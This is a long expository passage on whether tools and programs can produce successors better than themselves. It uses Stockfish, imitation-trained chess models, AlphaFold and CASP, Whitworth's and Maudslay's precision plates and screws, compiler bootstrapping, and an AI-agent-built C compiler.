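According to the Stockfish blog, version 11 was already 150 Elo points stronger than the version that had "famously lost a match". In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that scores positions inside the usual alpha-beta search. They trained the early networks on scores that the engine's own searches had given to millions of positions, much as Samuel had used search to correct his direct scores. In 2024, Stockfish 16.1 dropped the handwritten scoring rule altogether.

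Stockfish has kept improving. In the project's own tests, Stockfish 17, Stockfish 18 and the 2026 release, Stockfish 19, each gained up to 44 or 46 Elo points over the previous version. A 44-point lead means an expected score of about 56 per cent. Gains against an engine's predecessor may overstate gains against other opponents, but by 2024 Stockfish had also won the main league of the leading engine championship nine times in a row.

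People stopped being serious opponents for chess programs long ago. In 2006 the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost a match to Deep Fritz, which ran on an ordinary PC. Grandmasters who play the best engines now usually ask for a head start, such as an extra knight.

Stockfish's developers can improve a program that would easily beat any of them because they don't have to judge its moves. Someone proposes a change, and volunteers' computers play the changed version against the old one until the results are clear. A beginner at chess could read those results. A change worth two Elo points raises the expected score from 50 to only about 50.3 per cent, so a fair test can take tens of thousands of games.

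### A model that outplayed the players it copied

AlphaZero learns from winning and losing, while a model that only imitates people is trained to predict their moves, including the bad ones. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a model could still beat the people it imitates, using games from the chess website Lichess. They trained one model on games by players rated no higher than 1000, and two others with limits of 1300 and 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being told the rules or shown a board.

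The researchers then had each model play 300 games against Stockfish at three reduced levels. The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model with a limit of 1500 did not surpass its limit.

The effect depends on a setting called temperature, which determines how strongly a model favors the moves it assigns the highest probability. If the model gives a move probability p, at temperature τ it plays that move with probability proportional to p^(1/τ). At a temperature of 1, it plays each move as often as the people it learned from. As the temperature approaches 0, it almost always plays the move with the highest probability.

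Suppose that three players reach the same position. Each finds the best move half the time and otherwise makes a favourite blunder, which is different for each player. A model trained equally on all three would choose moves as follows:

| | Best move | Blunder 1 | Blunder 2 | Blunder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Second player | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Third player | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
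| Model at temperature 1 | 50% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Model at temperature 0.5 | 75% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Model near temperature 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model's choice near temperature 0 amounts to a majority vote among the players. They agree on the best move but make different blunders, so the best move gets the most votes. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the model can't outplay the best player at temperature 1. A model that copies the average of several players gets their average score, which can't be higher than the best player's.

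To find where the improvement came from, the researchers also compared moves at very low temperature with moves at temperature 1 in 100 games played by the model with a rating limit of 1000. The lower temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. We would expect this if weak players mostly lose through occasional blunders that a vote would prevent.

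Voting makes play worse when players share a mistake. If 70 per cent of them fall for the same trap and 30 per cent find the best move, a model at temperature 1 avoids the trap 30 per cent of the time, and a model near temperature 0 never does. Even without a shared mistake, players must choose the best move often enough for it to get the most votes. The proofs also assume that the model meets the same kinds of position in play as in training, so they offer little evidence about unfamiliar problems.

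Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model with a limit of 1500 failed because its training games lacked variety. Random mistakes may explain the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not the gap between players rated 1500 and 2000. Moves in the same position did vary less in the higher-rated games, but the researchers could measure this only in common positions, mainly openings and endgames, and they had only three sets of games to compare. Another explanation is that 1500 was about the highest rating a small model could reach when it had to keep track of the pieces from text alone. Two models with different training limits ended up near 1500, and the third couldn't get past it.

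Imitating one strong player is less promising. In 2024 a Google DeepMind team led by Anian Ruoss trained a larger model on positions that Stockfish had scored. The model reached grandmaster strength in fast online games without search, but it remained weaker than Stockfish. It learned only from Stockfish's scores, so nothing in its training could correct Stockfish's errors.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), by Natalie Abreu and colleagues, extended the work with simulated experts who each knew part of an invented collection of facts. It describes how a model can surpass these experts by cancelling their errors, by learning which expert to follow on each subject, or by combining facts that no single expert had put together. The last is closest to discovery. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that their chess models make discoveries, and they say that removing errors is not evidence that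 a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

### Exact rules and a free check

Hyatt was playing unaided when he lost to his program. Stockfish outplays its developers even when they have all their earlier tools, so the claim that no maker can build something better than itself at a task fails for them too. If the developers of Stockfish 19 had played against it by copying Stockfish 18's moves, they would still have lost. They play too far below the level of either engine for their own skill to make much difference.

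Like Crafty, though, Stockfish cannot write chess programs, so it is not its developers' successor. AlphaZero comes closer, since each version of its network plays the games that train the next. But a separate program, written by DeepMind's researchers, does the retraining. That program did not change during the nine hours of training, and even a network that played chess perfectly could not design a better network.

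Chess also makes improvement unusually easy to recognise. Its rules are exact, so a computer can play millions of games without a physical board, and the result of every game is clear and easy to check. Programs that predict protein structures had no comparable set of rules to work from and had to learn from laboratory measurements. Building a better scientist is harder still, because a new theory can take years to test, and experts may disagree about whether it passed.

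## How protein structure predictors learned what their makers did not know

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Organisms use about 20 kinds of amino acid, and their order along the chain, called the sequence, largely determines the shape. The shape affects what the protein can do. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* gives the example of myoglobin, which has a pocket for an iron-containing molecule that lets it store oxygen in muscle and release it again. Biologists can read sequences cheaply from genes, but measuring one shape takes months or years of laboratory work, so they have long wanted to predict shapes from sequences.

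No person can predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence unaided. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take only three positions relative to the one before it, the chain would have about 5 × 10^47 possible shapes. In the early 1950s, Linus Pauling used geometry to work out the regular coils and sheets that many proteins contain, and biologists hoped that similar reasoning would explain the rest. But the first measured structures were astonishingly irregular, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021). Later methods based on the physics of the chain worked for some small proteins but not for larger ones.

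By the early 1990s several groups claimed rapid progress, though some may have "predicted" structures they already knew. John Moult and others therefore started a blind contest in 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP. Every two years, laboratories give the organisers the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public. Teams submit predictions, and assessors compare them with the measured structures without knowing who made them.

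CASP's main score for single proteins is GDT_TS. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and check the position of one particular carbon atom in each amino acid. The score is

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of these atoms within 1 ångström of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. (An ångström, written Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.) If the percentages are 60, 80, 90 and 98, the score is 82. As a rough guide, Lupas and colleagues say that a score of 20 is little better than random, 50 means that the overall shape is right, and above 95 a prediction is as accurate as a model built from experimental data.

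### Positions that change together

In the first contests, the only reliable help was the measured structure of a related protein. Researchers suspected that related sequences could also help, even when nobody had measured the structure of any of them. Invented data for one protein in four species show why:

| Species | Charge at position 20 | Charge at position 50 | Charge at position 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
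| Human | + | + | − |
| Mouse | − | + | + |
| Yeast | + | − | − |
| Soil bacterium | − | − | + |

Positions 20 and 75 always have opposite charges. Opposite charges attract, so these positions may touch in the folded protein. If a mutation reversed one charge, the protein would fold badly until another mutation reversed the other. Position 50 changes independently of both.

Four species are far too few to rely on. If all the charges were random, about 300 of the 4,950 pairs of positions in a chain of 100 would show this perfect pattern by chance. With 30 independent sequences, almost certainly none would. Real sequences are harder to interpret because they share ancestors and their patterns are rarely perfect.

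Correlations can also be indirect. If position 20 touches 75, and 75 touches 90, then 20 and 90 may change together without touching. From about 2010, researchers handled this much better by analysing all pairs at once, and in 2017 neural networks improved the results again. At CASP13 in 2018, the best scores on hard targets rose from about 40 to over 60. DeepMind's first version of AlphaFold won that contest but made the best prediction for only about a third of the targets.

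### How AlphaFold 2 works

DeepMind then replaced the whole design. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe a program that works as follows:

1. It searches databases for related sequences and lines them up position by position. One of the databases contains about 2.2 billion sequences. The program also looks for measured structures of related proteins.
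2. It sets up one table for the aligned sequences and another with an entry for every pair of positions in the protein.
3. A neural network with 48 blocks repeatedly updates each table using the other. It adjusts the pairs in groups of three, because distances have to be consistent. If A is 5 Å from B, and B is 5 Å from C, then A and C cannot be more than 10 Å apart.
4. Another part of the network turns the tables into a structure. It starts with every amino acid at the same point, then moves and rotates each one separately. It can break the chain while doing this, which lets it correct one region without disturbing the others.
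5. The program feeds the result back through the network several times. It also estimates how accurate each part of the final structure is.

The researchers trained extra networks to show what structure the program had reached after each block. The program found the right structure for one protein within the first few blocks, but it kept rearranging the pieces of ORF8, a difficult protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, until nearly the last block.

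The network learned to do this from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures. Laboratories had determined the structures of around 100,000 unique proteins, and DeepMind trained on those released by the end of April 2018. During training, a program lines up the predicted and measured structures at one amino acid, calculates how far each predicted atom is from its measured position, and repeats this at the other amino acids. It then adjusts the network to reduce the errors. This method also penalises mirror images, in which all the distances between atoms are right but the protein has the wrong handedness.

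DeepMind then used the trained network to predict structures for 355,993 more sequences, and kept the predictions in which the network was most confident. It trained a new network from scratch, with 75 per cent of the examples coming from these predictions and the rest from measured structures. The new network was considerably more accurate. This is a little like AlphaZero's learning from its own games, except that the rules of chess determined who had won. The predicted structures were selected only by the network's own confidence, so training on them could have reinforced its confident errors.

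At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 was far ahead of every other entry:

| Measure | AlphaFold 2 | Best of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Median error in the protein's backbone | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| Median error over all atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |
| GDT_TS on target T1100 | About 80 | About 55 |

Its median GDT_TS of 92.4 was slightly below the 95 in the rough guide, but Lupas and colleagues, who were among the assessors, consider it within the range of experimental structures.

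The assessors had wondered whether the unidentified team was cheating, and T1100 let them check. Lupas's group had collected X-ray data on this protein but had failed for almost a decade to work out its structure, so DeepMind had no known answer to copy. When the group used AlphaFold 2's prediction as a starting point, they solved the structure readily.

### AlphaFold 3 and the plateau

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* describes how the developers also replaced the main part of the network with one that does not rely on positions changing together.

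Protein predictions at CASP16, held in 2024, improved only modestly on AlphaFold 2, according to the organisers' overview, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025). The best scores on single proteins had hardly changed since 2022. The organisers think most predictions are already as close to the measured structures as experimental error allows, and some have helped laboratories correct small mistakes in their own structures.

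This limits the check as well as the predictors. A contest that scores predictions against measurements cannot reward a prediction for being more accurate than the measurement, whereas two chess engines can always play each other to find out which is better.

Experimental error does not explain all the slow progress. Predictions of protein complexes, where several chains fit together, improved enormously in 2022 but only a little in 2024, and the organisers believe they can improve further. On the contest's website, CASP (2026) writes that the 2024 results suggest a "performance plateau".

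The first rankings from CASP17 came out in November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, for China's Xinhua news agency, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin won several categories. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs side by side and selects from their results. The news came from the supercomputing centre itself, and the report gives no accuracy figures, so it is unclear whether the plateau has ended.

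General-purpose language models have also started to do some of this work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that about 11 per cent of the structures one of its models designed had bound to their targets in laboratory tests, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. But OpenAI's models were still well behind specialised tools at predicting three-dimensional structures.

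### Where the predictions fail

AlphaFold 2 became much less accurate when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences, while having more than about 100 made little difference. Jumper and colleagues tested this by removing two large databases of sequences, many of them from microbes in soil and seawater. Removing either one lowered the average score on the CASP14 proteins by less than a point, but removing both lowered it by 6.1 points, and a few proteins lost more than 20.

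Antibodies are a harder case because an immune system can produce a new one within weeks, so the antibody and its target have no long history of changing together. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that one team in CASP16 succeeded on over 60 per cent of its antibody targets without using AlphaFold as its main method. The team combined an older, physics-based method with AlphaFold, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues are unsure how much the older method contributed. The company Geodesic Intelligence has since claimed 79 per cent for its own model against 47 per cent for AlphaFold 3, according to DonanımHaber's *Yeni nesil ilaçların önünü açacak yapay zekâ*.

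Many proteins also change shape as they work, and a program trained to give one likely structure may miss the others. CASP16 had ten targets with several distinct shapes, and the assessors counted five as partial successes. Only one prediction of a previously unseen shape was highly accurate, and the archive already contained distant relatives of that protein with a similar shape. In another test, teams had to predict the range of positions a short, flexible link between two parts of a protein can take. None of the 35 entries came close to matching both kinds of experimental data they were compared with.

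Results are worst for molecules unlike those in the training data. CASP16 included 42 targets made wholly or partly of RNA, a relative of DNA that also folds. Almost all predictions were poor unless the archive contained a similar structure, and neural networks did no better than older methods. RNA may be inherently harder to predict, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is that far fewer RNA structures are available for training.

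AlphaFold 3 did better than every CASP16 team at placing drug-like molecules on proteins, although only about half its predictions were accurate enough to be useful to a chemist. Most of these proteins were well-known drug targets, and other research has found that accuracy falls sharply for new ones. The teams were also poor at predicting how strongly the molecules bind. Their best rankings had a correlation of 0.42 (Kendall's τ) with the measured ones, which means they put about 71 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Giving the teams the measured structures did not improve these predictions.

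### Data that the program could not collect

AlphaFold's makers did not have the skill they gave it. They knew a lot about geometry and chemistry and built some of that knowledge into the network, but none of them could look at a protein's sequence and tell how it folds, and neither could other experts. For the target T1100, 12 of the 20 best teams submitted a structure from the same public prediction program, in some cases with small adjustments. Lupas and colleagues suspect that the problem was too hard for the human mind.

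That goes further than the chess results, because Hyatt could play chess. But programs have not replaced expert judgement throughout the field. *Protein-protein interaction prediction in the pre- and post-AlphaFold era*, a report on a separate blind contest, found that human predictors still did better on difficult complexes, particularly those with antibodies, RNA or DNA. Those predictors had software, so the result is weak evidence of their unaided ability.

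The program's ability came from two outside sources of information. The first was an archive of measured protein structures. Its 100,000 proteins would represent 100,000 years of laboratory work if each took a year, while the main training run took about 11 days. Lupas and colleagues put the public investment behind the data at many billions of dollars. The second source was evolution. Organisms whose essential proteins didn't fold properly tended to die, so the surviving sequences reflect billions of years of selection. The makers didn't need to understand either source in detail to build a program that could learn from both.

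In principle, a builder could do without these records. A protein folds according to the laws of physics, so a large enough simulation might predict its shape from the sequence alone, much as a program could find perfect chess moves from the rules alone. In practice, such simulations are too slow or too inaccurate for most proteins, so builders relied on the records instead.

AlphaFold 2 could not collect more of either record, so a better-designed successor trained on the same archive might improve very little. AlphaFold 3's small gains on proteins fit that explanation, but they may also reflect the limit on what CASP can measure. Better evidence comes from adding data. According to IRIB News' *هوش مصنوعی با دادههای محرمانه، سرعت کشف دارو را افزایش میدهد*, a group of drug companies trained an open program, OpenFold3, on more than 20,000 of their private structures, and it did much better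 than models trained on public data. The article relays a report in *Nature* and gives no figures for the improvement.

A chain of successors could stall in the same way. If each system needs new measurements to improve on the last, the chain can advance only as fast as laboratories produce them, however clever the systems become. For example, the Protein Data Bank released 116 structures made only of RNA in 2024. At that rate, laboratories would need more than 800 years to measure 100,000 of them.

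The rate at which laboratories measure structures could rise. OpenBind, a project with British government funding, aims to measure 500,000 complexes of proteins and drug-like molecules in five years, or about 270 a day. Predictors can also speed up laboratory work, as AlphaFold 2 did when it helped Lupas's group interpret X-ray data they already had. A system that designed and ran experiments could speed it up further, but it would still have to wait for the results.

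## Tools that make better tools: machine tools and compilers

AlphaFold's developers relied on measurements that others had already made. Early nineteenth-century engineers had no perfectly flat surface or accurate screw to copy, yet they made plates and screws more accurate than the tools they used. A compiler, which is a program that translates other programs into a form that computers can run, can also translate itself into a faster version, but normally only once.

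### Flat plates from tools that are not flat

The moving parts of a planing machine slide along flat surfaces, and the machine copies any curve in those surfaces onto the metal it planes. When the toolmaker Joseph Whitworth began work, mechanics made their best surfaces by planing and then grinding. "They were never true," he recalled, in an account reprinted in Grace's Guide's *Joseph Whitworth*. He replaced grinding with scraping, and fitted two plates together as follows:

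1. Coat one plate thinly with colour.
2. Rub the other plate over it, so that the high spots pick up colour.
3. Scrape those spots down by hand.
4. Repeat until the colour spreads evenly.

The plates now fit each other, but they may not be flat. If one bulges in the middle and the other has a matching hollow, the colour will still spread evenly. Whitworth therefore added a third plate and scraped all three until each fitted both of the others.

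Let a, b and c be the heights of the bulges in the middle of the three plates, with a negative number for a hollow. Two plates fit when the bulge in one fills the hollow in the other, so

a + b = 0, b + c = 0 and a + c = 0.

The first two equations imply that a = c. The third then becomes 2a = 0, so all three heights are zero.

Suppose plate A bulges by 6 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) and plate B has a hollow of 6, so they fit. A workman scrapes plate C until it fits A, so C also has a hollow of 6. B and C then touch only around the edges when he puts them together. He scrapes the edges of both by the same amount until they fit, and if he does this perfectly, both are flat. He can then scrape A to match. In practice he has to repeat the process several times. *Instructions For Originating Straight Edges And Trial Plates Or Planometers*, from Charles Holtzapffel's nineteenth-century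 handbook on turning, uses each plate in turn as the "arbiter" between the other two.

CircuitousRoot, a website on old workshop methods, warns that the usual explanation of the three plates is oversimplified. Plates can have errors other than bulges and hollows. Jim Ash, quoted in *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces*, describes three square plates that each have two diagonally opposite corners high and the other two low. If the workman turns one plate over onto another like the page of a book, high corners meet low corners, so all three pairs fit even though none of the plates is flat. Turning one plate by 90 degrees exposes the error, because high corners then meet high corners.

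At least one shape that isn't flat can pass both tests, although Ash believed that only flat plates could. If the height at a point is proportional to xy(x² − y²), where x and y are distances from the centre of the plate, the plates fit in every pair and still fit after a quarter turn. They stop fitting when the workman slides one across the other. Plates must be flat if every pair fits, still fits after a quarter turn, and keeps fitting as one plate slides across the other in any direction.

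The scraper is a hand-held blade. It only has to remove less metal than the error that remains, and doesn't have to be flat. The accuracy comes from the colour test, which reveals errors far too small to see. The test also limits how accurate the surface can be. *The testing of plane surfaces* (1912) says that the only way to originate a true plane is to make three, and that such planes are true only "within the limits" of the colouring process.

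Whitworth may not have invented the method. He had worked in London for the engineer Henry Maudslay, and James Nasmyth, who also worked for Maudslay, said the shop made its plates in threes and used them daily. Nasmyth thought the method was already very old, according to English and American Tool Builders' *Henry Maudslay* (1916). The Science Museum Group's *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box* also describes Whitworth as following Maudslay.

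### Screws that correct other screws

In a screw-cutting lathe, a long screw called the lead screw moves the cutting tool along a rotating rod. Any unevenness in the lead screw ends up in the new thread. Maudslay's lathe "can only transfer to the work whatever accuracy is built into it", according to *Screw-Thread Cutting by the Master-Screw Method since 1480*. Repeated copying alone would make screws less accurate. If each copy adds an independent error of typical size e, a screw 100 copies removed from the original has a typical error of 10e.

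Maudslay made his first lead screws without copying an existing thread. He pressed a slanted knife against a turning cylinder of soft metal or wood, and the slant drove the cylinder along while the knife marked a spiral. According to *English and American Tool Builders*, he made hundreds of screws this way and used the best of them in his first screw-cutting lathe, a few years before 1800.

He then looked for ways to make a lathe cut a more accurate screw than its own. One was to link two lead screws so that the tool followed the average of their motions. If their errors are independent and about equal in size, averaging makes the error about 30 per cent smaller. A long nut also averages out the faults of individual threads, because it grips many at once. One of his screws had 50 threads to the inch and a nut 12 inches long, which gripped 600 threads.

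Maudslay eventually made a brass screw seven feet long whose length was off by less than a sixteenth of an inch, or about one part in 1,300. Holtzapffel explains in *Maudslay's Methods Of Originating Screws* that correcting so small an error with gears would have required a wheel with at least 1,000 teeth and another with one tooth fewer. Maudslay instead mounted the cutting tool on a lever that slid along a bar. When he set the bar at a slight angle, the lever shifted the tool by a tenth of the bar's displacement. Moving one end of the bar by five eighths of an inch corrected the full sixteenth. If he misplaced the bar by 1/32 of an inch, the new screw would be off by only 1/320 of an inch.

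The lever let him make a fine correction with a coarse adjustment, but he knew the length was wrong only because he had compared the screw with a standard measure.

In 1810 Maudslay and his friend Barton each made a 15-inch screw, using different methods. Side by side, the two screws agreed along their whole length and seemed perfect. The men gave them to Edward Troughton, a maker of scientific instruments, who measured groups of threads through a pair of microscopes. Troughton found errors everywhere, including threads coarser in some places than in others. Without the microscopes, Maudslay and Barton would have had no reason to continue, but according to Holtzapffel both went back to work and eventually succeeded.

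Better screws made better measuring instruments possible, and those instruments exposed smaller errors. Whitworth's measuring machine used two flat parallel surfaces and a screw with 20 threads to the inch. A large wheel marked in 500 divisions turned the screw, so one division moved a surface by 1/10,000 of an inch. This small movement determined whether a steel bar held between the surfaces stayed in place or fell.

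| Object | Accuracy, or smallest difference it could show |
|---|---|
| A good workman's shaft or cylinder before Whitworth's gauges | 1/32 inch |
| Maudslay's bench micrometer | 1/1,000 inch |
| Whitworth's workshop gauges | 1/10,000 inch |
| Whitworth's finest measuring machines | Less than 1/1,000,000 inch |

The last figure comes from an obituary of Whitworth in Grace's Guide. An instrument that can detect a difference that small may still measure a length with a much larger error. Modern machines are better documented. *Three Dimensional Metrology*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes a measuring machine whose movements repeated to within about 25 nanometres, or a millionth of an inch. The tightest grade in the international standard for ball screws, which are low-friction screws used in machine tools, allows the travel to vary by about 4 micrometres in 300 millimetres, or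 about one part in 75,000.

People kept this process going by choosing what to measure, noticing the errors and designing the corrections. None of the lathes was a successor to Maudslay, but his workshop shows that a builder can use inaccurate tools to make accurate ones if it can find the remaining errors.

### A compiler that translates itself

Programmers write source code, which people can read, in languages such as C. A compiler translates it into machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out. An optimising compiler also tries to make the machine code run faster. For example, if a program multiplies 60 by 24 on every pass through a loop, the compiler can replace the multiplication with 1,440.

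A compiler is itself a program, often written in the language it translates, so some other program has to translate it the first time. In 1962 Tim Hart and Mike Levin at MIT wrote a compiler for the language Lisp in Lisp. They ran it on an interpreter, a program that runs source code directly, and had it translate its own source.

Suppose a programmer has an old compiler that produces slow code, and writes the source code of a new one that produces fast code. She can then run three passes:

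| Pass | Compiler that does the translating | Time taken | Result of translating the new source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old compiler | 15 minutes | A, a slow program that produces fast code |
| 2 | A | 20 minutes | B, a fast program that produces the same fast code |
| 3 | B | 10 minutes | An exact copy of B |

A is slow because the old compiler translated it. B is twice as fast because A translated it with the new optimizations. But A and B are translations of the same source, so they must give the same output for the same input. A produced B from the new source in the second pass, so B must also produce B when it receives that source in the third. This is a fixed point, a state that a process returns unchanged, and every later pass would also produce B.

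The developers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, use this result to find mistakes. A full build has three stages. The computer's existing compiler builds the stage 1 compiler, stage 1 builds stage 2, and stage 2 builds stage 3. The build then compares the files from stages 2 and 3. If they differ, stage 2 has probably translated something incorrectly.

A match doesn't guarantee that the compiler is sound, though. Ken Thompson explained why in a 1984 lecture. Someone could alter a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program, and adds the same alteration whenever it compiles a new copy of the compiler. They could then delete every trace from the source. The altered compiler would translate the clean source into another altered compiler, and stages 2 and 3 would still match, just as two curved plates can.

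David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist, proposed a remedy that also resembles the third plate. A tester translates the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to translate the source again. If the final file is identical to the suspect one, the suspect compiler matches its source, unless the second compiler contains the same hidden trick.

Some compilers can gain a little from extra passes. For example, a compiler that searches for improvements until a time limit expires will get through more of the search if it runs faster. If doubling the amount of searching makes the resulting code 5 per cent faster, the third pass produces a compiler 5 per cent faster than B, because B searches twice as much as A. That compiler searches only 5 per cent more than B, which makes the code it produces about 0.3 per cent faster, and all the later passes together add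 less than a tenth of that. The process still reaches a fixed point, but takes a few more passes.

### Chiang's argument from compilers

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang used compilers as evidence against an intelligence explosion in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a 2021 essay for *The New Yorker*. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* says the essay is about the worry that programs will design endlessly better versions of themselves. Chiang gives the compiler as a real example of a program that can improve itself but stops after one improvement.

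Believers in a possible intelligence explosion had already accepted this about compilers. Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) compares a self-optimising compiler to a man who earns $100,000 a year, buys one $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. His income rises once and then stays the same. If he instead started with $100,000 in bonds at 5 per cent and reinvested four fifths of the interest, his holdings would grow by 4 per cent every year.

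To test whether a feedback loop is strong, Yudkowsky imagines adding a large improvement from outside and asks how much faster the next improvements would come. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had received computers from ten years in the future, without any of the knowledge behind them, chip development would have sped up only slightly. A commenter objected that engineers could not simulate new chips without up-to-date computers. Whitworth's measuring machine would probably have helped Maudslay more, because errors he couldn't detect held up his work in 1810. Compiler B would produce the same file on a computer ten times faster, but in one minute instead of ten.

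The main weakness in Chiang's example is that a compiler's job is to produce a program that does exactly what the source code specifies, not to redesign it. If GCC translated its own source into a compiler with a cleverer method of optimisation, its developers would treat that as a bug. The compiler stops after one improvement because of the job people gave it, so we can't infer that a program whose job was to invent better methods would stop too.

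Chiang could fairly answer that inventing better methods is the hard part, and that people did almost all of it when he wrote. People do less of it now that systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve rewrite programs and keep the versions that score best. But his example shows that a program can operate on its own code and make itself faster without getting any better at finding further improvements.

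### The full employment theorem

Compiler writers have a theorem that no compiler is ever the best possible, so there will always be work for them to do. Andrew Appel's textbook on compilers calls it the full employment theorem. It is easiest to prove for programs that take no input, when the best compiler is the one that always finds the shortest program with the same behaviour:

1. The shortest program that runs for ever and prints nothing is a single instruction that jumps back to itself.
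2. The best compiler would turn every silent program that runs for ever into this one-instruction loop, and would never do so to a program that stops.
3. So anyone could find out whether a silent program ever stops by compiling it and looking at the result.
4. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this question correctly in every case.
5. So the best compiler does not exist.

Given any compiler C that always finishes and never makes a mistake, we can write a better one. We first write a silent program D that contains a copy of C and of its own source. D uses C to compile itself, then stops if the result is the one-instruction loop and runs for ever otherwise. C can't turn D into the loop, because D would then stop and C's output would be wrong. So D runs for ever, and C fails to shorten it as far as possible. We can then write a compiler C+ that produces the loop when its input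 is D and otherwise does whatever C does, which makes it better than C on D and equally good on everything else.

The procedure in the previous paragraph finds a better compiler for any correct compiler, including C+, so it is wrong to say, as people sometimes do, that no general procedure can. A machine could repeat it forever, but each compiler would improve on the one before only in how it handles a single useless program. No procedure can find every possible improvement, because it would then have answered Turing's question. Nor can any procedure check, for every proposed compiler, that it makes no mistakes.

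The series of compilers is much like the agents X+ and X++, each of which ranks above the last because it has one more axiom. Improvement on this measure can continue forever and still be almost useless. Even useful improvements can be slow. In 1998 Todd Proebsting, a researcher at Microsoft, estimated that 36 years of work on optimisation had made typical programs about four times as fast, which is about 4 per cent a year.

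### A compiler written by AI agents

In February 2026, Anthropic published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, in which Carlini describes setting 16 copies of its Claude Opus 4.6 model to work on the same code for two weeks. Each copy claimed a task by creating a text file, did the work, merged it with the others' changes, and started again in a new session. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000, they wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines.

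The compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three kinds of processor. It could also compile the database SQLite, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passed 99 per cent of the tests in most compiler test suites, including one that GCC's developers use to find bugs. The agents had no internet access while they worked, but Claude had presumably seen the source code of other compilers in training.

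Carlini did not write the compiler, but he set the goal and some of the design, such as the intermediate form in which the compiler holds a program while optimising it. He put most of his effort into the tests, which he says had to be nearly perfect because Claude would otherwise solve the wrong problem. When new features began to break old ones, he added automatic checks to stop the agents from submitting code that did this.

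His most useful test depended on GCC. The agents could work separately while there were hundreds of small tests to pass, but Linux was one enormous test. All 16 kept finding the same bug, fixing it and overwriting one another's work. Carlini therefore had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and Claude's compiler compile the rest. If the kernel ran, the bug was not in Claude's share. If it failed, the agent could hand more of those files to GCC until it had narrowed down the fault. With 1,024 files and a single faulty one, halving the suspects each time would find it in ten tests. (In some cases, two files worked separately and failed only together, which took further work to find.)

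The compiler had serious faults. The code for the first step of starting Linux on an ordinary PC has to fit in 32 kilobytes, but Claude's came to over 60, so the compiler called GCC for this part. The compiler's own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were still unreliable. The programs it produced ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but only partly succeeded, because new features and repairs often broke something else.

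Chris Lattner, who created the compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026). Lattner thinks AI coding automates implementation, which makes software design more important. That fits the division of labour here, since people designed C, the test suites and GCC.

The result is still evidence against one reading of Chiang's argument. The agents wrote and revised the source code of a compiler, which a compiler cannot do. According to Carlini, the previous model, Opus 4.5, could write a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, while older Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler.

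But the agents did not build their own successor, or even a tool that would obviously help build one. The compiler can't translate itself either, because the agents wrote it in Rust and it accepts only C.

### Why the plates keep improving

Scraping has a fixed point too. If all three plates were flat, they would take the colour evenly and the workman would have nothing left to remove. How well compiler B optimises is limited by the source code its author wrote, whereas geometry determines what counts as flat, and a workman can make a plate flatter than any surface he has ever seen.

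The workman gets closer because every rubbing gives him outside information about where the metal is too high. When a compiler translates itself, it receives only the source code it had before, so everything it produces in later passes could be worked out from the old compiler and that source. GCC's comparison of stages 2 and 3 can detect a mistake, but it doesn't show how to optimise better.

A weak check also lets the process stop at the wrong shape. With only two plates, any pair of matching curves will pass, and the workman will stop. A third plate rules out bulges and hollows, and turning and sliding the plates rules out the other shapes. A better check can restart a process that seemed finished, as Troughton's microscopes did. Once the plates are as flat as the best available test can show, they will get no flatter until someone improves the test.

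Compilers can also get outside information. In profile-guided optimisation, the compiler uses a record of which parts of a program run most often to concentrate on those parts. GCC's developers can apply this to GCC itself, and their documentation reports that doing so made an old version about 7 per cent faster at compiling C programs. Repeating this would add little speed, because the compiler can use the record only in ways its source code already provides for. A programmer who studies the same measurements can change the source, so people can keep improving compilers long after self-compilation has stopped helping.

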